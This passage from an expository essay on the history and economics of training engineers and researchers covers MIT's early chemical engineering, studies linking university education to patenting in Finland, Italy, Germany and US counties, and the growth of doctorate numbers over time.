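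MIT's physics department began a course in electrical engineering in 1882, the same year that Darmstadt created its chair. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York that September, so industry was ahead of the professors, as in Germany. The National Academies contrast electrical engineering with mechanical engineering, which had grown out of the machine shop. Electrical engineers came to technology from science, without a workshop tradition, and typically worked as employees of large companies.

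Teaching in the older branches of engineering also became more scientific, partly because American professors, like German ones, wanted the respect of their colleagues in the sciences. Colleges looked down on engineering students, and the honour society Phi Beta Kappa would not admit them.

In 1888 MIT introduced Course X, the first four-year curriculum in chemical engineering, according to MIT's *The Philosophy of Chemical Engineering*. At first it was little more than a mixture of existing classes in chemistry and mechanical engineering. Two chemistry professors then disagreed about what the school should become, as Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph* recounts. Arthur Noyes, who had a doctorate from Leipzig, wanted a university based on pure science, with a graduate school. In 1903 he opened a German-style research laboratory for physical chemistry, paying half the cost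 himself, and it soon produced MIT's first PhDs. William Walker wanted MIT to remain an engineering school that trained the builders and leaders of industry. He thought students could learn to apply theory only by working on real industrial problems, including costs, materials, markets and safety. In 1908 he founded a rival laboratory for applied chemistry, which did contract research for firms.

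### A few operations for many plants

Industrial chemists traditionally learned one product at a time, so a chemist who knew how to make soda knew little about making sugar. In 1915 Arthur D. Little, a consulting chemist and an ally of Walker's, proposed dividing every process into what he called unit operations, physical steps such as heating, distilling and filtering. A few of these steps recur in very different plants.

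| Product | Some of the operations needed |
|---|---|
| Beet sugar | extraction, filtration, evaporation, crystallisation, drying |
| Salt from brine | evaporation, crystallisation, filtration, drying |
| Soda by the ammonia process | absorption of gases, filtration, distillation |
| Gasoline | heat transfer, distillation, absorption of gases |

An engineer who understood filtration could therefore work on sugar, salt or soda. Each operation had its own mathematics. In distillation, the vapour above a boiling mixture contains a higher proportion of the substance that evaporates more easily than the liquid does. Benzene evaporates about 2.5 times as readily as toluene, another liquid from coal tar, so a mixture of equal parts gives off vapour with about 2.5 parts of benzene to one of toluene, or 71 percent benzene. Condensing this vapour and boiling it again raises the ratio to 6.25 to one,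 or 86 percent, and a third round gives 94 percent. A distillation column does the same thing continuously on a stack of trays, with vapour rising and liquid running down.

The engineer can therefore estimate how many trays a column needs before anyone builds it. For alcohol and water, the ratio changes as the proportion of alcohol rises, so the calculation uses measured values, but the method is the same. In 1925 Warren McCabe and Ernest Thiele, both at MIT, showed how to read the number of trays off a graph.

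Calculations like these were useful because a firm could not design a plant from a chemist's laboratory results alone. Landau and Rosenberg (1991), in *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, point out that enlarging the laboratory's tubes and retorts is often physically impossible and rarely economical. A vessel ten times as wide and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the surface area, so a reaction that stays cool in a flask may overheat in a tank. A large plant that worked was worth the trouble because, by an industry rule of thumb, doubling capacity raises the cost of construction by only about 50 to 60 percent.

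George Davis, an English consultant, had anticipated part of Little's idea in a 1901 handbook organised around much the same operations. *The early history of chemical engineering*, a reassessment of how the subject began, finds that unit operations played no part in the first courses, taught in the 1880s. MIT put the idea into a form other schools could copy. In 1923 Walker, his younger colleague Warren Lewis and William McAdams published *Principles of Chemical Engineering*, which became the standard textbook.

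German firms long kept chemists, who developed the reactions, separate from mechanical engineers, who built the equipment. *America's High-Tech Triumph* argues that this became a serious handicap once chemicals came from oil and plants grew larger. In the mid-1950s one German company quadrupled its output of a petrochemical by building three more identical production lines, which avoided the difficulties of a larger plant but gave up the savings. The contrast can be overstated, though. Landau and Rosenberg call the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia the first great milestone of chemical engineering, and BASF developed it in Germany before Little had coined his term. Carl Bosch, who led the work, had studied metallurgy and mechanical engineering at Berlin's Technische Hochschule and then taken a doctorate in chemistry at Leipzig. America also had large supplies of oil and a huge home market,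 so it would probably have built big plants even without MIT.

### Working for industry

In 1916 Walker and Lewis started the School of Chemical Engineering Practice with Little's support. *M.I.T.'s School of Chemical Engineering Practice*, by Mattill, explains that students spent part of their course at MIT stations inside working plants, where a resident teacher supervised them. They could test what they had learned on full-sized equipment, much as Riedler's students did in Berlin, but in factories that had to make a profit.

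Lewis also took his subject into the oil industry. In 1919 Standard Oil of New Jersey created a development department and hired him as a consultant. At the time, refiners had to stop their stills periodically to scrape out coke, a hard residue of carbon. Lewis worked on making the process continuous, and by 1924 he had introduced stills that ran under a partial vacuum, where oil boils at a lower temperature and leaves less coke. MIT rewrote its courses to include the new designs. In 1927 Robert Haslam, head of the Practice School, assembled a team of fifteen MIT staff and graduates, who set up a research organisation for Standard Oil at Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Several of the most important new refining processes before the Second World War came from this laboratory.

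The average yield of gasoline from crude oil rose from 18 percent in 1914 to 36 percent in 1927, but Lewis deserves only part of the credit. Much of the rise must have come from cracking, which breaks heavy oil molecules into lighter ones. William Burton, who had a doctorate from Johns Hopkins, had commercialized cracking at Standard Oil of Indiana by 1913.

After the First World War, MIT began selling its expertise to firms more systematically through its Technology Plan. Member companies could consult the staff, use the libraries and laboratories, and search a card index of MIT's 14,000 living graduates for specialists to hire. By January 1920 more than 120 companies had joined, including American Telephone and Telegraph, according to The Harvard Crimson's *"Technology Plan" Welcomed by Scores of Industrial Corporations Throughout Land*, and Cornell had started a similar scheme. An MIT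 official told the newspaper that the contracts came to more than $7 million. This is hard to believe, since the sixteen independent engineering schools in Mann's study together spent about $2.3 million in 1914–15.

Eric Gilliam, who has written a series of essays on early MIT, thinks this applied work was very productive, and mentions research on city water supplies, the corrosion of iron and steel, and the clarity of speech on telephone lines. MIT argued that payment for useful knowledge was the most legitimate support a scientific school could seek.

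### Did industry help the school or narrow it?

Some alumni complained that the arrangement had professors competing with their own former students for consulting work, and Gilliam quotes the industrialist Coleman du Pont's reply that a real MIT man "has no fear of competition". The more serious worry was about what MIT would study. A firm that pays for research usually wants an answer to its own problem and may not want competitors to read it. If professors and their assistants spend most of their time on such work, students may learn to solve only today's problems. Noyes lost the argument inside MIT and moved to California, where he helped turn a small technical college into the California Institute of Technology.

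David Noble argued in *America by Design* (1977) that large corporations had shaped engineering education to supply themselves with suitable employees. MIT's close ties with firms are consistent with this. Christophe Lecuyer calls the kind of engineering school that MIT created "permeable" in *Academic Science and Technology in the Service of Industry* (1998). Industry obviously influenced courses at other colleges too, and by 1917 some offered specialisations in cement, ceramics or automobiles.

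Mann reported that practising engineers ranked technique last among the qualities of a good engineer, behind character, resourcefulness, judgment, efficiency and understanding of people, so the demand for narrow training did not necessarily come from employers. He blamed the overcrowded timetable on college departments, which decided for themselves how much of their own subject students needed. He also objected that students learned two years of theory before they saw what it was for. He thought they should start by running and repairing a machine such as a dynamo, and work out the physics from there.

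Unit operations also show that industrial work need not narrow a subject. Little and Walker studied many factories and found principles common to all of them, which pure chemists had no reason to look for. However, much of the praise for this history comes from people close to it. Ralph Landau, for example, held a doctorate in chemical engineering from MIT and had founded a firm that designed chemical processes.

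By 1930 some of MIT's most powerful industrial supporters wanted more science there. Gerard Swope of General Electric and Frank Jewett of Bell Telephone Laboratories, both members of MIT's governing board, helped persuade the Princeton physicist Karl Compton to become president. Their companies already had large laboratories for applied work, so they presumably had less need for a university that did the same than for graduates who understood the physics behind new devices. Compton hired John Slater to rebuild the physics department and in 1932 gave the sciences their own school, equal in rank to engineering. MIT still worked for industry, but it now gave basic research much more weight.

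Whether a school should teach specialised skills or fundamentals depended partly on which firms it served. A paper mill without a laboratory could use a graduate who knew how to analyse its chemicals. General Electric could teach its own methods and wanted people who would still be useful when those methods changed. In a survey of its own teaching, MIT (1949) argued that a thorough grounding in fundamentals keeps graduates valuable to industry as demand for specialists rises and falls.

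## Does training more people cause more invention?

Engineering graduates invent more than other people, and towns near universities often have more industry, but neither fact shows that training causes invention. A school can make inventors of people who would otherwise have done something else. It can also select people who would have invented anyway, and if that is mostly what schools do, doubling the number of places would add few inventions. Or it can draw inventive people from elsewhere, in which case its town's gain is largely another's loss. Dittmar and Meisenzahl's comparison of German towns and Valencia Caicedo and Maloney's of American counties can't separate these possibilities, because both measure outcomes by place and don't follow the people who studied there.

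To follow individuals, economists need records that link each person's schooling to their patents. These records are much better for the twentieth century than the nineteenth, so most of the evidence comes from later expansions of the same kinds of school.

### Three new technical universities in Finland

In 1945 two Finnish universities taught engineering, a large one in Helsinki and a small Swedish-speaking one in Turku. Oulu, more than 600 kilometres from Helsinki, began to teach it in 1959, Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969. Finland's yearly intake of engineering students rose from 600 to 1,800 in less than twenty years.

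*Education and Invention* (Toivanen and Väänänen, 2011) linked American patents from 1988 to 1996 to official records of Finns born between 1932 and 1963, and found 2,328 inventors. A third of the inventors had a master's degree or doctorate in engineering, compared with 2.2 percent of other people. Over the nine years, university engineers averaged about 0.11 more patents than people of the same age, sex and native language without such a degree. This difference includes both the effect of the training and existing differences between people who choose it and people who don't.

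To separate the two, Toivanen and Väänänen used distance to a technical university as an instrument. They measured the road distance from each person's birthplace to the nearest one in the year that person turned 18. Living 100 kilometres closer made a person roughly 10 percent more likely to become a university engineer. They then tested whether people who were more likely to study engineering because of distance also patented more. They estimated that an engineering degree added 0.23 patents over the nine years, or 0.30 when they also allowed for the father's education, so it took three or four extra engineers to produce one extra patent. In these estimates, the gap between men's and women's patenting also disappeared, which suggests that women patented less mainly because few of them had studied engineering.

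The effect is surprisingly large, more than twice the simple difference between engineers and others. If technical universities had mostly been selecting people who would have invented anyway, the estimated effect should have been smaller than that difference. Toivanen and Väänänen think that people who studied engineering only because a university was nearby were more inventive than the typical engineering student. Good students are not necessarily inventive, so a school that selects for academic ability may miss inventive people.

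The other explanation is that distance is a poor instrument. Toivanen and Väänänen admit that areas near a technical university may also have the kind of industry that patents a lot, and they did not limit their comparisons to people within the same region. Including the father's education also lowers distance's score on the usual test of instrument strength from more than 80 to about 7, below the threshold of 10. The estimate of 0.30 is then so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from almost zero to 0.6.

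A simpler calculation compares people born in the surrounding province who turned 18 in the nine years before a university opened with those who turned 18 in the nine years after.

| New university | Engineers, before and after | Inventors, before and after | Extra inventors per 100 extra engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu, 1959 | 0.7% → 2.2% | 0.04% → 0.19% | 9 |
| Tampere, 1965 | 3.1% → 4.0% | 0.18% → 0.28% | 11 |
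| Lappeenranta, 1969 | 3.4% → 4.1% | 0.10% → 0.16% | 8 |

In the province around Helsinki, which had a technical university all along, the corresponding ratio was only 2 to 4. However, the numbers are small, with the count around Lappeenranta going from 14 inventors to 22. The calculation also credits the new engineers with every additional inventor, although the older group around Oulu was aged 48 to 64 when the patents were filed and may have been moving out of research.

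Toivanen and Väänänen estimated that without the three new universities, Finns would have received 13 to 20 percent fewer American patents, depending on the form of the equation. Their abstract describes this as a 20 percent increase, but measured against the number of patents Finns would have received without the universities, the increase is 15 to 25 percent.

It is unclear whether another country could repeat Finland's result. If a degree has the same effect on everyone, any policy that produces more engineers will produce more patents. If it works mainly on inventive people who would not have left home to study, a country that already trains such people will gain less. A statistical test found no sign that the effect differs between people, but Toivanen and Väänänen call the evidence thin. Finland was also moving from an economy based on natural resources to one based on invention, so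 new engineers could find work. Nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. Some might have added more to the economy in another job, even if they had patented less.

### Italian technicians go to university

Italy changed who could study engineering and science at university without moving any schools. Until 1960, only graduates of academic high schools could take degrees in those subjects. A 1961 law also admitted pupils from industrial high schools, who learned applied science for jobs in manufacturing. Their numbers were capped until 1965.

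Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, followed 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973, 869 of whom later patented. They compared industrial pupils who finished before and after the reform, and used academic pupils, who could always study science, to account for other changes over the period. Among those who finished in 1965 or later, the share of industrial pupils who earned a science or engineering degree rose by about 17 percentage points relative to academic pupils.

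The extra education hardly changed how many industrial pupils became inventors. The share showed no clear change among those who left school between 1961 and 1968, and fell by 1.1 percentage points among those who left later. Pupils in the top quarter of their final exam, however, became much less likely to patent. Before the reform, 7.4 percent of them had become inventors, and this share fell by 3.2 points for those who left between 1965 and 1968 and by 4.0 points for those who left later. Among the other three-quarters, the share rose by 1.2 points for those who left in 1965–68. Because this group was three times as large, its gain roughly cancelled the top quarter's loss in those years.

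The best pupils patented less because the degree let them work outside manufacturing. Before 1961, a gifted industrial pupil often went to work for a manufacturer, close to the machines. Kellogg Insight's *STEM Degrees Are Good for Careers* (2017) describes one such inventor who patented a process for removing acidic gases from gas mixtures and another who patented a device for testing power screwdrivers. With a degree, more of these pupils became self-employed engineers or took public posts. Only 0.6 percent of self-employed engineers in the data ever patented, compared with 1.6 percent of employees in private firms. Weaker pupils with degrees mostly stayed in manufacturing, where they rose to management and became more involved in developing new products.

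The lost patents may not have been very valuable. An Italian who wants an American patent has to pay for a translation and probably a local attorney, so Bianchi and Giorcelli treat American patents as a sign of quality. Top pupils who took a degree after the reform were about as likely to get an American patent as similar pupils before it. Among weaker pupils with degrees, the share with an American patent rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

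University also changed what people invented. Among industrial pupils who patented, the share with a patent in chemistry, medicine or information technology rose by 26 percentage points in 1965–68 and 22 points in 1969–73, compared with inventors from academic schools. Those who took degrees moved away from industrial processes. Inventors who left industrial schools after the reform without earning a science or engineering degree did not move towards chemistry or medicine, so a general change in technology is unlikely to explain the shift. German dye firms had needed university chemists for similar reasons, since people can improve a machine by working beside it but are unlikely to find a new drug that way.

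The Italian study has its own weaknesses, including that it covers only one, unusually inventive city. Bianchi and Giorcelli cannot observe which older pupils would have gone to university if the law had let them, so they match older pupils to later graduates by sex, school and exam results. The matched pupils may still differ in ambition, which school records do not measure. The reform may also have attracted different children to industrial schools. Pupils who had chosen their school before the law passed show the same pattern, but the estimates for the best of them who took degrees are imprecise.

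The Finnish and Italian results are easier to reconcile given what people would have done without the degree. In Finland they would probably have taken a shorter engineering course or a degree in another subject. In Italy they would often have taken a technical job in a factory that took out patents. A degree adds to invention when it brings people closer to work where they can invent, but it sometimes took the best Italian pupils further from such work.

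### Who gets the chance

Selection starts long before university. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million Finns born between the early 1950s and 1981, of whom 9,844 had applied for a European patent by 2013. Children of the highest-income parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-income parents. The gap is about as wide in the United States. This is puzzling because Finland has much lower income inequality and, for people born since the mid-1960s, free education through university.

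Much of the link between parents' income and children's invention disappears when Aghion and colleagues compare children whose parents had similar education. Well-paid parents were usually well educated, and their education seems to have mattered more than their income. But educated parents may also pass on ability, so the researchers use distance again, this time from the parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Parents who were more likely to earn a master's degree because they lived close to a university had children who were considerably more likely to invent. The effect was larger for sons in absolute terms, but larger for daughters relative to the small share of them who became inventors. The results were similar for men whose army intelligence test scores the researchers could include.

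These findings are evidence against the idea that schools only select people who would have become inventors anyway. If that were true, it should not matter whether a child's mother grew up near a university. The findings also suggest that many able children never reach the point where a university could select them. In the 1970s, Finland stopped sorting pupils into different types of school and moved them all into comprehensive schools, and the effect of parents' education on invention became markedly weaker. A country can therefore get more inventors by changing its schools for children, without adding places at technical universities.

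The earlier objection to using distance applies here too, perhaps more strongly. A parent born near a university was often from in or near a town, may have stayed there, and may have raised the child close to the university and to firms that hired engineers. Aghion and colleagues control for characteristics of the parents' municipalities and use the openings of new universities, but they cannot rule out every advantage of growing up in such a place.

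### Doctoral students without their professors

The best students go to the best departments, so the later success of a famous professor's students may owe little to the professor. In German mathematics in the 1920s, for example, students often changed universities, and the strongest tended to move to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates. A quarter of those who took a PhD at one of the ten best departments later held a chair, about twice the share among those who took one elsewhere.

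The Nazi dismissal of professors lets historians separate the effect of teachers from that of students. In April 1933 the new government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, counts 41 mathematicians dismissed in 1933 and 1934, out of 224 at 33 German universities and technical universities. They had been far more productive than average and accounted for 47 percent of the profession's recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, and David Hilbert, its most famous, told the education minister that there was really no mathematics left there. Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Munich, Hamburg and many others lost none.

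Waldinger studied all 690 people in his records who earned a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited work its professors published between 1925 and 1932. He compared changes in students' results in departments that lost professors with changes in departments that did not, allowing for permanent differences between departments and for changes that affected every department in a given year. Some departments, including Giessen and Bonn, lost a professor who was weaker than his colleagues, so their average quality rose. This helps separate the effect of staff quality from the disruption caused by a dismissal.

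| Outcome for the doctoral student | Average | Effect of a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The effects are large, about half the average in every row. Jewish students do not explain them, since there were few and excluding them made no difference. But a student whose supervisor had to flee lost the person who would have recommended him for a job, as well as a good teacher, and may have had to change his subject halfway through. The estimates therefore probably include some harm from the disruption as well as the benefit of a better teacher. Mathematics papers are also very different from industrial inventions.

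Established researchers seem to depend much less on their department colleagues. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, finds that the quality of a professor's department had no effect on his own productivity, although losing good co-authors reduced it. So a strong department matters most while people are learning to do research, which fits what happened at Giessen. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities, and finds that losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced a department's output four times as much as losing 10 percent of the buildings and equipment. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still affected them decades later.

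Even the best training does not reliably produce researchers. According to CEPR's *Do superstar advisors create star students?*, half of economics PhD graduates from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and similar universities publish next to nothing in the six years after graduating.

### Colleges, prisons and asylums

An economist measuring a college's effect on its surroundings would ideally assign colleges to places at random. Michael Andrews noticed that American states had sometimes come close to this. North Dakota drew lots in 1882 to decide where to put its two universities. In Georgia, a committee voted 23 times on a site for a technical college without reaching a majority, then chose Atlanta over Macon by one vote on the 24th ballot. Ezra Cornell and Andrew White each wanted their university in his own home town. It went to Cornell's Ithaca rather than White's Syracuse because an employer in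 Syracuse had once cheated Cornell of his wages.

Andrews (2023), in *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?*, compares counties that won such contests with the runners-up, before and after the decision. The runners-up show roughly what would have happened in the winning counties without a college. Getting a college led to 62 percent more patents a year.

Andrews then looked up the patentees in old college yearbooks. Only 12 percent of the patents in a college's county came from its alumni or faculty. Suppose a runner-up county has 100 patents a year and the college county has 162. Alumni and faculty would account for about 19 of the 162. Even if the county would have had none of those 19 without the college, they would make up less than a third of the 62 extra patents.

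Most of the rest seems to come from population growth. The winning counties' population grew by about 65 percent relative to the runners-up, according to the American Economic Association's *Colleges and local economic growth* (2023). If patents rise by 62 percent and population by 65 percent, patents per person hardly change. In an earlier version of the study, *The Role of Universities in Local Invention* (2018), Andrews attributes almost three-quarters of the patents in college counties to people who had moved there.

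Some runner-up counties received another state institution instead, such as the state capital, a prison or an insane asylum. Prisons and asylums don't train inventors, but they employ people and bring in trade. Counties with colleges produced only slightly more patents than counties with these other institutions. It also made little difference to patenting whether a college taught engineering and agriculture or divinity and the classics, which is hard to explain if its graduates were producing most of the inventions.

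The size of the effect is uncertain. It was 40 percent in the 2018 version and 48 percent in Andrews's later preprint, where the share from alumni and faculty was only 5 percent. Few counties received a consolation prize, so a moderate advantage of colleges over prisons could be hard to detect. Holding population constant is also a problem, because the college may have drawn engineers and firms to the county. A graduate who moves to Chicago and patents there is counted in Chicago, so county patent counts understate the college's value as a school.

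Andrews argues that studies which treat college locations as random, including Toivanen and Väänänen's, greatly overstate the colleges' effects, because the places that won colleges differ from the average place. Aghion and colleagues reply, in effect, that chance played a considerable and documented part in politicians' choice of the Finnish sites. If so, the Finnish results are more reliable than Andrews suggests, but nobody has a list of Finnish runner-up sites to check them against.

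Andrews applied the same method to land-grant colleges in *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output* (2019). Counties that won a college had more patents than the runners-up, including more agricultural patents. Their farm yields and output improved only a little, though, and the estimates are imprecise. Land-grant colleges seem to have done less than other colleges for local population and invention, but more for crop yields and new crop varieties. Their effect on innovation was largest after Congress increased funding for agricultural research, which suggests that research money mattered as well as the presence of a college.

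The weak result for farms has two possible explanations. The colleges' discoveries may have been of little use to farmers, or they may have been so easy to copy that farmers in the runner-up county adopted them almost as quickly. In the second case, the comparison would show no difference even if every farm in the state had benefited. Experiment stations published bulletins to spread such discoveries among farmers.

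### From one county to the whole country

These studies make it hard to believe that schools only select people who would have become inventors anyway. In Finland, distance to an engineering school affected who became an engineer, and those people then patented more. Italian graduates moved into chemistry and medicine, and German students did worse when they lost good professors. How much training adds is much less certain, because it depends on who the extra students are, who teaches them and what jobs they take. Andrews's findings are compatible with this, because a college can turn some of its students into inventors while most of the extra patents in its county come from people who moved there.

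Multiplying the 62 percent gain for one county by the number of colleges does not give the national effect. Suppose two counties have ten inventors each, and a college in one attracts two inventors from the other. The college county now has twelve and the other eight, a difference of 50 percent, but the country still has twenty. If instead the college attracts nobody but trains four new inventors, who all leave for New York, the two counties still have ten inventors each. The comparison then shows no effect, although the country has gained four inventors. Local estimates can therefore be too high or too low, including those for German towns near universities, which may have drawn some of their factories from towns farther away.

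Even estimates for individuals can't simply be added up to give the effect of a large expansion, because the expansion changes the conditions for everyone else. Italy's reform raised enrolment in science and engineering by 216 percent. Bianchi (2015), in *The Effects of Educational Expansions*, finds that students in these subjects then learned less, because the universities were overcrowded and their classmates were less well prepared. Some academic pupils who would have studied science chose other subjects, and there is evidence that the incomes of science students fell. A study that compares one student with another can easily miss these effects if both attended the same crowded lectures.

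Some students' career gains can also come at others' expense. German universities had a limited number of chairs in mathematics, so when a student from a strong department got one, another candidate usually missed out. Better teaching could raise every student's chance of writing a good paper, but they could not all become professors unless the universities created more posts.

A nationwide expansion, such as Denmark's large increase in doctoral places, comes closer to showing whether a country can increase invention by training more people. The national result includes the effects of crowding and of people moving between towns. But because the whole country expands at once, there is no comparable place without the expansion to show what would have happened otherwise.

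## How long does it take to make a researcher, and how fast can their number grow?

A government that pays for more doctoral places this year will wait five or six years for the first extra graduates, and perhaps ten more before some of them train students of their own. The training lag, the time between a decision to train more researchers and their first results, depends on which stage of the training pipeline changes. It is only as long as hiring takes if engineers who left for other jobs return to research, but about twenty years if schools interest more ten-year-olds in physics.

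### From college to a first grant

Liebig's students could finish a PhD in one to three years. In the United States in 2024, people who received a doctorate in science or engineering had a median age of 30.7, according to NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile*, which draws on the government's yearly census of new doctorates. They had started the doctoral programme a median of 5.6 years earlier and finished college a median of 8.0 years earlier.

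| Field (United States, 2024) | Median age at doctorate | Years since bachelor's degree | Years since starting the doctoral programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 29.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 29.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Engineering | 30.1 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 30.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Computer and information sciences | 30.8 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Social sciences | 33.2 | 10.3 | 6.0 |
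| Health sciences | 34.4 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

The doctorate takes between five and six years in every field, so most of the difference in graduates' ages comes from what they did before starting. Health sciences graduates spend the least time in the programme but are the oldest when they finish, presumably because many of them worked first.

Many scientists then take a postdoctoral position (postdoc), a temporary research job under an established scientist that commonly lasts two to five years. The share of life scientists who held a postdoc three or four years after their doctorate rose from 6 percent in 1973 to 29 percent in 1995, according to Romer (2001), *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. A biomedical researcher usually becomes independent with a first major grant from the National Institutes of Health. The average age at which scientists with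 a PhD won this grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to about 43 by the late 2010s.

Inventors often skip some of these stages. For example, most of the Finnish inventors in Toivanen and Väänänen's study had no advanced degree in engineering. The long training matters most for people who will run laboratories and train others.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that training takes longer partly because knowledge accumulates, so each generation of inventors has to learn more before adding anything new. People can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and work with others who know the rest. Either way, each person can do less alone. If Jones is right, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams.

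Researchers now start later. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which scientists did the work that later won them a Nobel Prize rose by 5.83 years, according to History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers*, which summarises Jones's figures. The age at great technological achievements rose by 4.86 years, and the age at a first patent by 6.57 years. The first-patent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Jones's patent data start in 1975, so he must have extrapolated a trend over a few decades to a whole century.

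An ageing population could raise these averages even if nobody started later. To account for this, Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, looks at how productive innovators were at each age. He finds that over the century, Nobel Prize winners and great inventors came to produce much less when young and did not make up for it after middle age. By his estimate, innovators at the end of the century were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at the beginning. A person who starts at 31 instead of 23 and works until 65 has 34 productive years instead of 42, a loss of 19 percent. The loss in output is larger if people are most inventive when young.

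Teams have also grown. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found in 2007 that the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, and the average American patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000. Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors changed fields between consecutive patents, and found that they did so less over time. Even *against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post whose title rejects the idea, lists evidence that fits the idea, collected by the economics writer Matt Clancy. For example, researchers contribute to several fields less often than they used to, and gain less when they do.

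The theory also predicts that people in a field with more to learn will work in larger teams and specialise more, but will not start later than people in other fields. If one field demanded extra years of study for the same income, students would avoid it, so people who enter it learn a narrower part of it instead. Jones found roughly this pattern among inventors.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) ran a later test using the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of work they had barely seen. They found that teams then grew faster in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than in those where they had been weak. This is better evidence than a long-term trend, because email and cheaper travel should have affected all branches alike.

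The age may also be rising because young scientists are waiting for jobs. Between 1970 and 1997, the median time to a doctorate in the life sciences rose from six years to eight. The share of life scientists without a permanent full-time job in science five or six years after graduating rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 39 percent in 1995. There was more biology to learn by then, but that doesn't explain why people who already had a doctorate could not find a permanent post.

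The age at doctorate has not kept rising either. Across all fields, the American median fell from 33.7 in 1995–99 to 31.4 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from the growing share of doctorates in science and engineering, where graduates are younger than average. Still, if the burden of knowledge is increasing, it now seems to show up more in narrower specialties, larger teams and years as a postdoc than in longer doctorates.

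### Training as reproduction

Only researchers can train researchers, so their number can grow somewhat like a population. Suppose each supervisor trains R people who later become supervisors themselves, and one generation of supervisors follows another after G years. After G years there are R times as many supervisors, and after 2G years R × R times as many. A population growing steadily at rate g multiplies by e^(gG) in G years, where e is about 2.718. Setting this equal to R gives:

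g = ln(R) / G

For example, if R = 5 and G = 15, the number of supervisors can grow by about 10.7 percent a year (ln 5 / 15 = 1.609 / 15 = 0.107) and double in six and a half years. Other values give quite different results.

| Future supervisors per supervisor (R) | Generation of 15 years | Generation of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no growth | no growth |
| 2 | 4.6% a year, doubles in 15 years | 2.8% a year, doubles in 25 years |
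| 5 | 10.7% a year, doubles in 6.5 years | 6.4% a year, doubles in 10.8 years |
| 10 | 15.4% a year, doubles in 4.5 years | 9.2% a year, doubles in 7.5 years |

Shorter generations speed growth more than larger classes do. Doubling R from 5 to 10 raises the growth rate from 10.7 to 15.4 percent, while halving G from 15 years to 7.5 raises it to 21.5 percent.

Fifteen years is probably too short for a generation of researchers today. A doctorate and postdoc take about ten years, and supervisors take on students throughout their careers, so the average student may start ten years or more into a supervisor's career. Generations could be shorter in the nineteenth century. Hofmann, for example, was 27 when he left Germany to run the Royal College of Chemistry.

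R is also much smaller than the number of doctorates a professor supervises. According to the National Science Foundation's *US Doctorates in the 20th Century*, only about half of the US citizens who received PhDs in 1999 and had jobs lined up went into higher education. At that rate, a professor would need ten doctoral students to produce five academics, and some of those five would never supervise anyone.

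### How fast did researchers actually multiply?

The historian Derek de Solla Price estimated in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries, whether he counted scientists or publications. That is about 5 to 7 percent growth a year. Broad counts that included mediocre work doubled in about 10 years, while stricter ones took 15 or even 20. Price also saw that such growth had to stop, because otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people.

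The number of American doctorates awarded each year grew at a rate near the top of Price's range. Universities reported 382 in 1900, but about a third were for off-campus work or no work at all, from institutions without proper doctoral programmes, and another 8 to 10 percent were honorary. The National Science Foundation puts the number of genuine research doctorates at about 250. By 1970 there were 29,498 a year, so the number had doubled roughly every ten years. To sustain that rate, each supervisor has to train about three future supervisors if a generation is 15 years, or five to six if it is 25.

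| Country and period | Doctorates per year, start and end | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1900–1957 | 382 → 8,611 | 5.6% | 13 years |
| United States, 1957–1973 | 8,611 → 33,755 | 8.9% | 8 years |
| United States, 1973–1985 | 33,755 → 31,297 | −0.6% | – |
| United States, 1985–1998 | 31,297 → 42,683 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| United States, 1998–2024 | 42,683 → 58,131 | 1.2% | 58 years |
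| China, 1999–2025 | about 10,000 → 112,900 | nearly 10% | 7 to 8 years |

The number of doctorates awarded each year in the United States had its fastest sustained growth after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for graduate fellowships, and federal agencies expanded their own fellowships and research grants. The annual number of doctorates rose by only 13 percent between 1957 and 1960, since most people who graduated in those years had started before Sputnik, but it tripled over the next ten years.

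In the 1960s the number of American doctorates doubled about every six years, slightly faster than in the illustration. It could grow this fast for a decade without waiting for a new generation of professors, because existing professors can take on more students at once and new universities can hire people who would otherwise have done something else. About 70 more institutions were awarding doctorates by the end of the decade. A country can sustain this kind of growth for some years, but each supervisor ends up with more and more students unless enough of the new graduates become supervisors.

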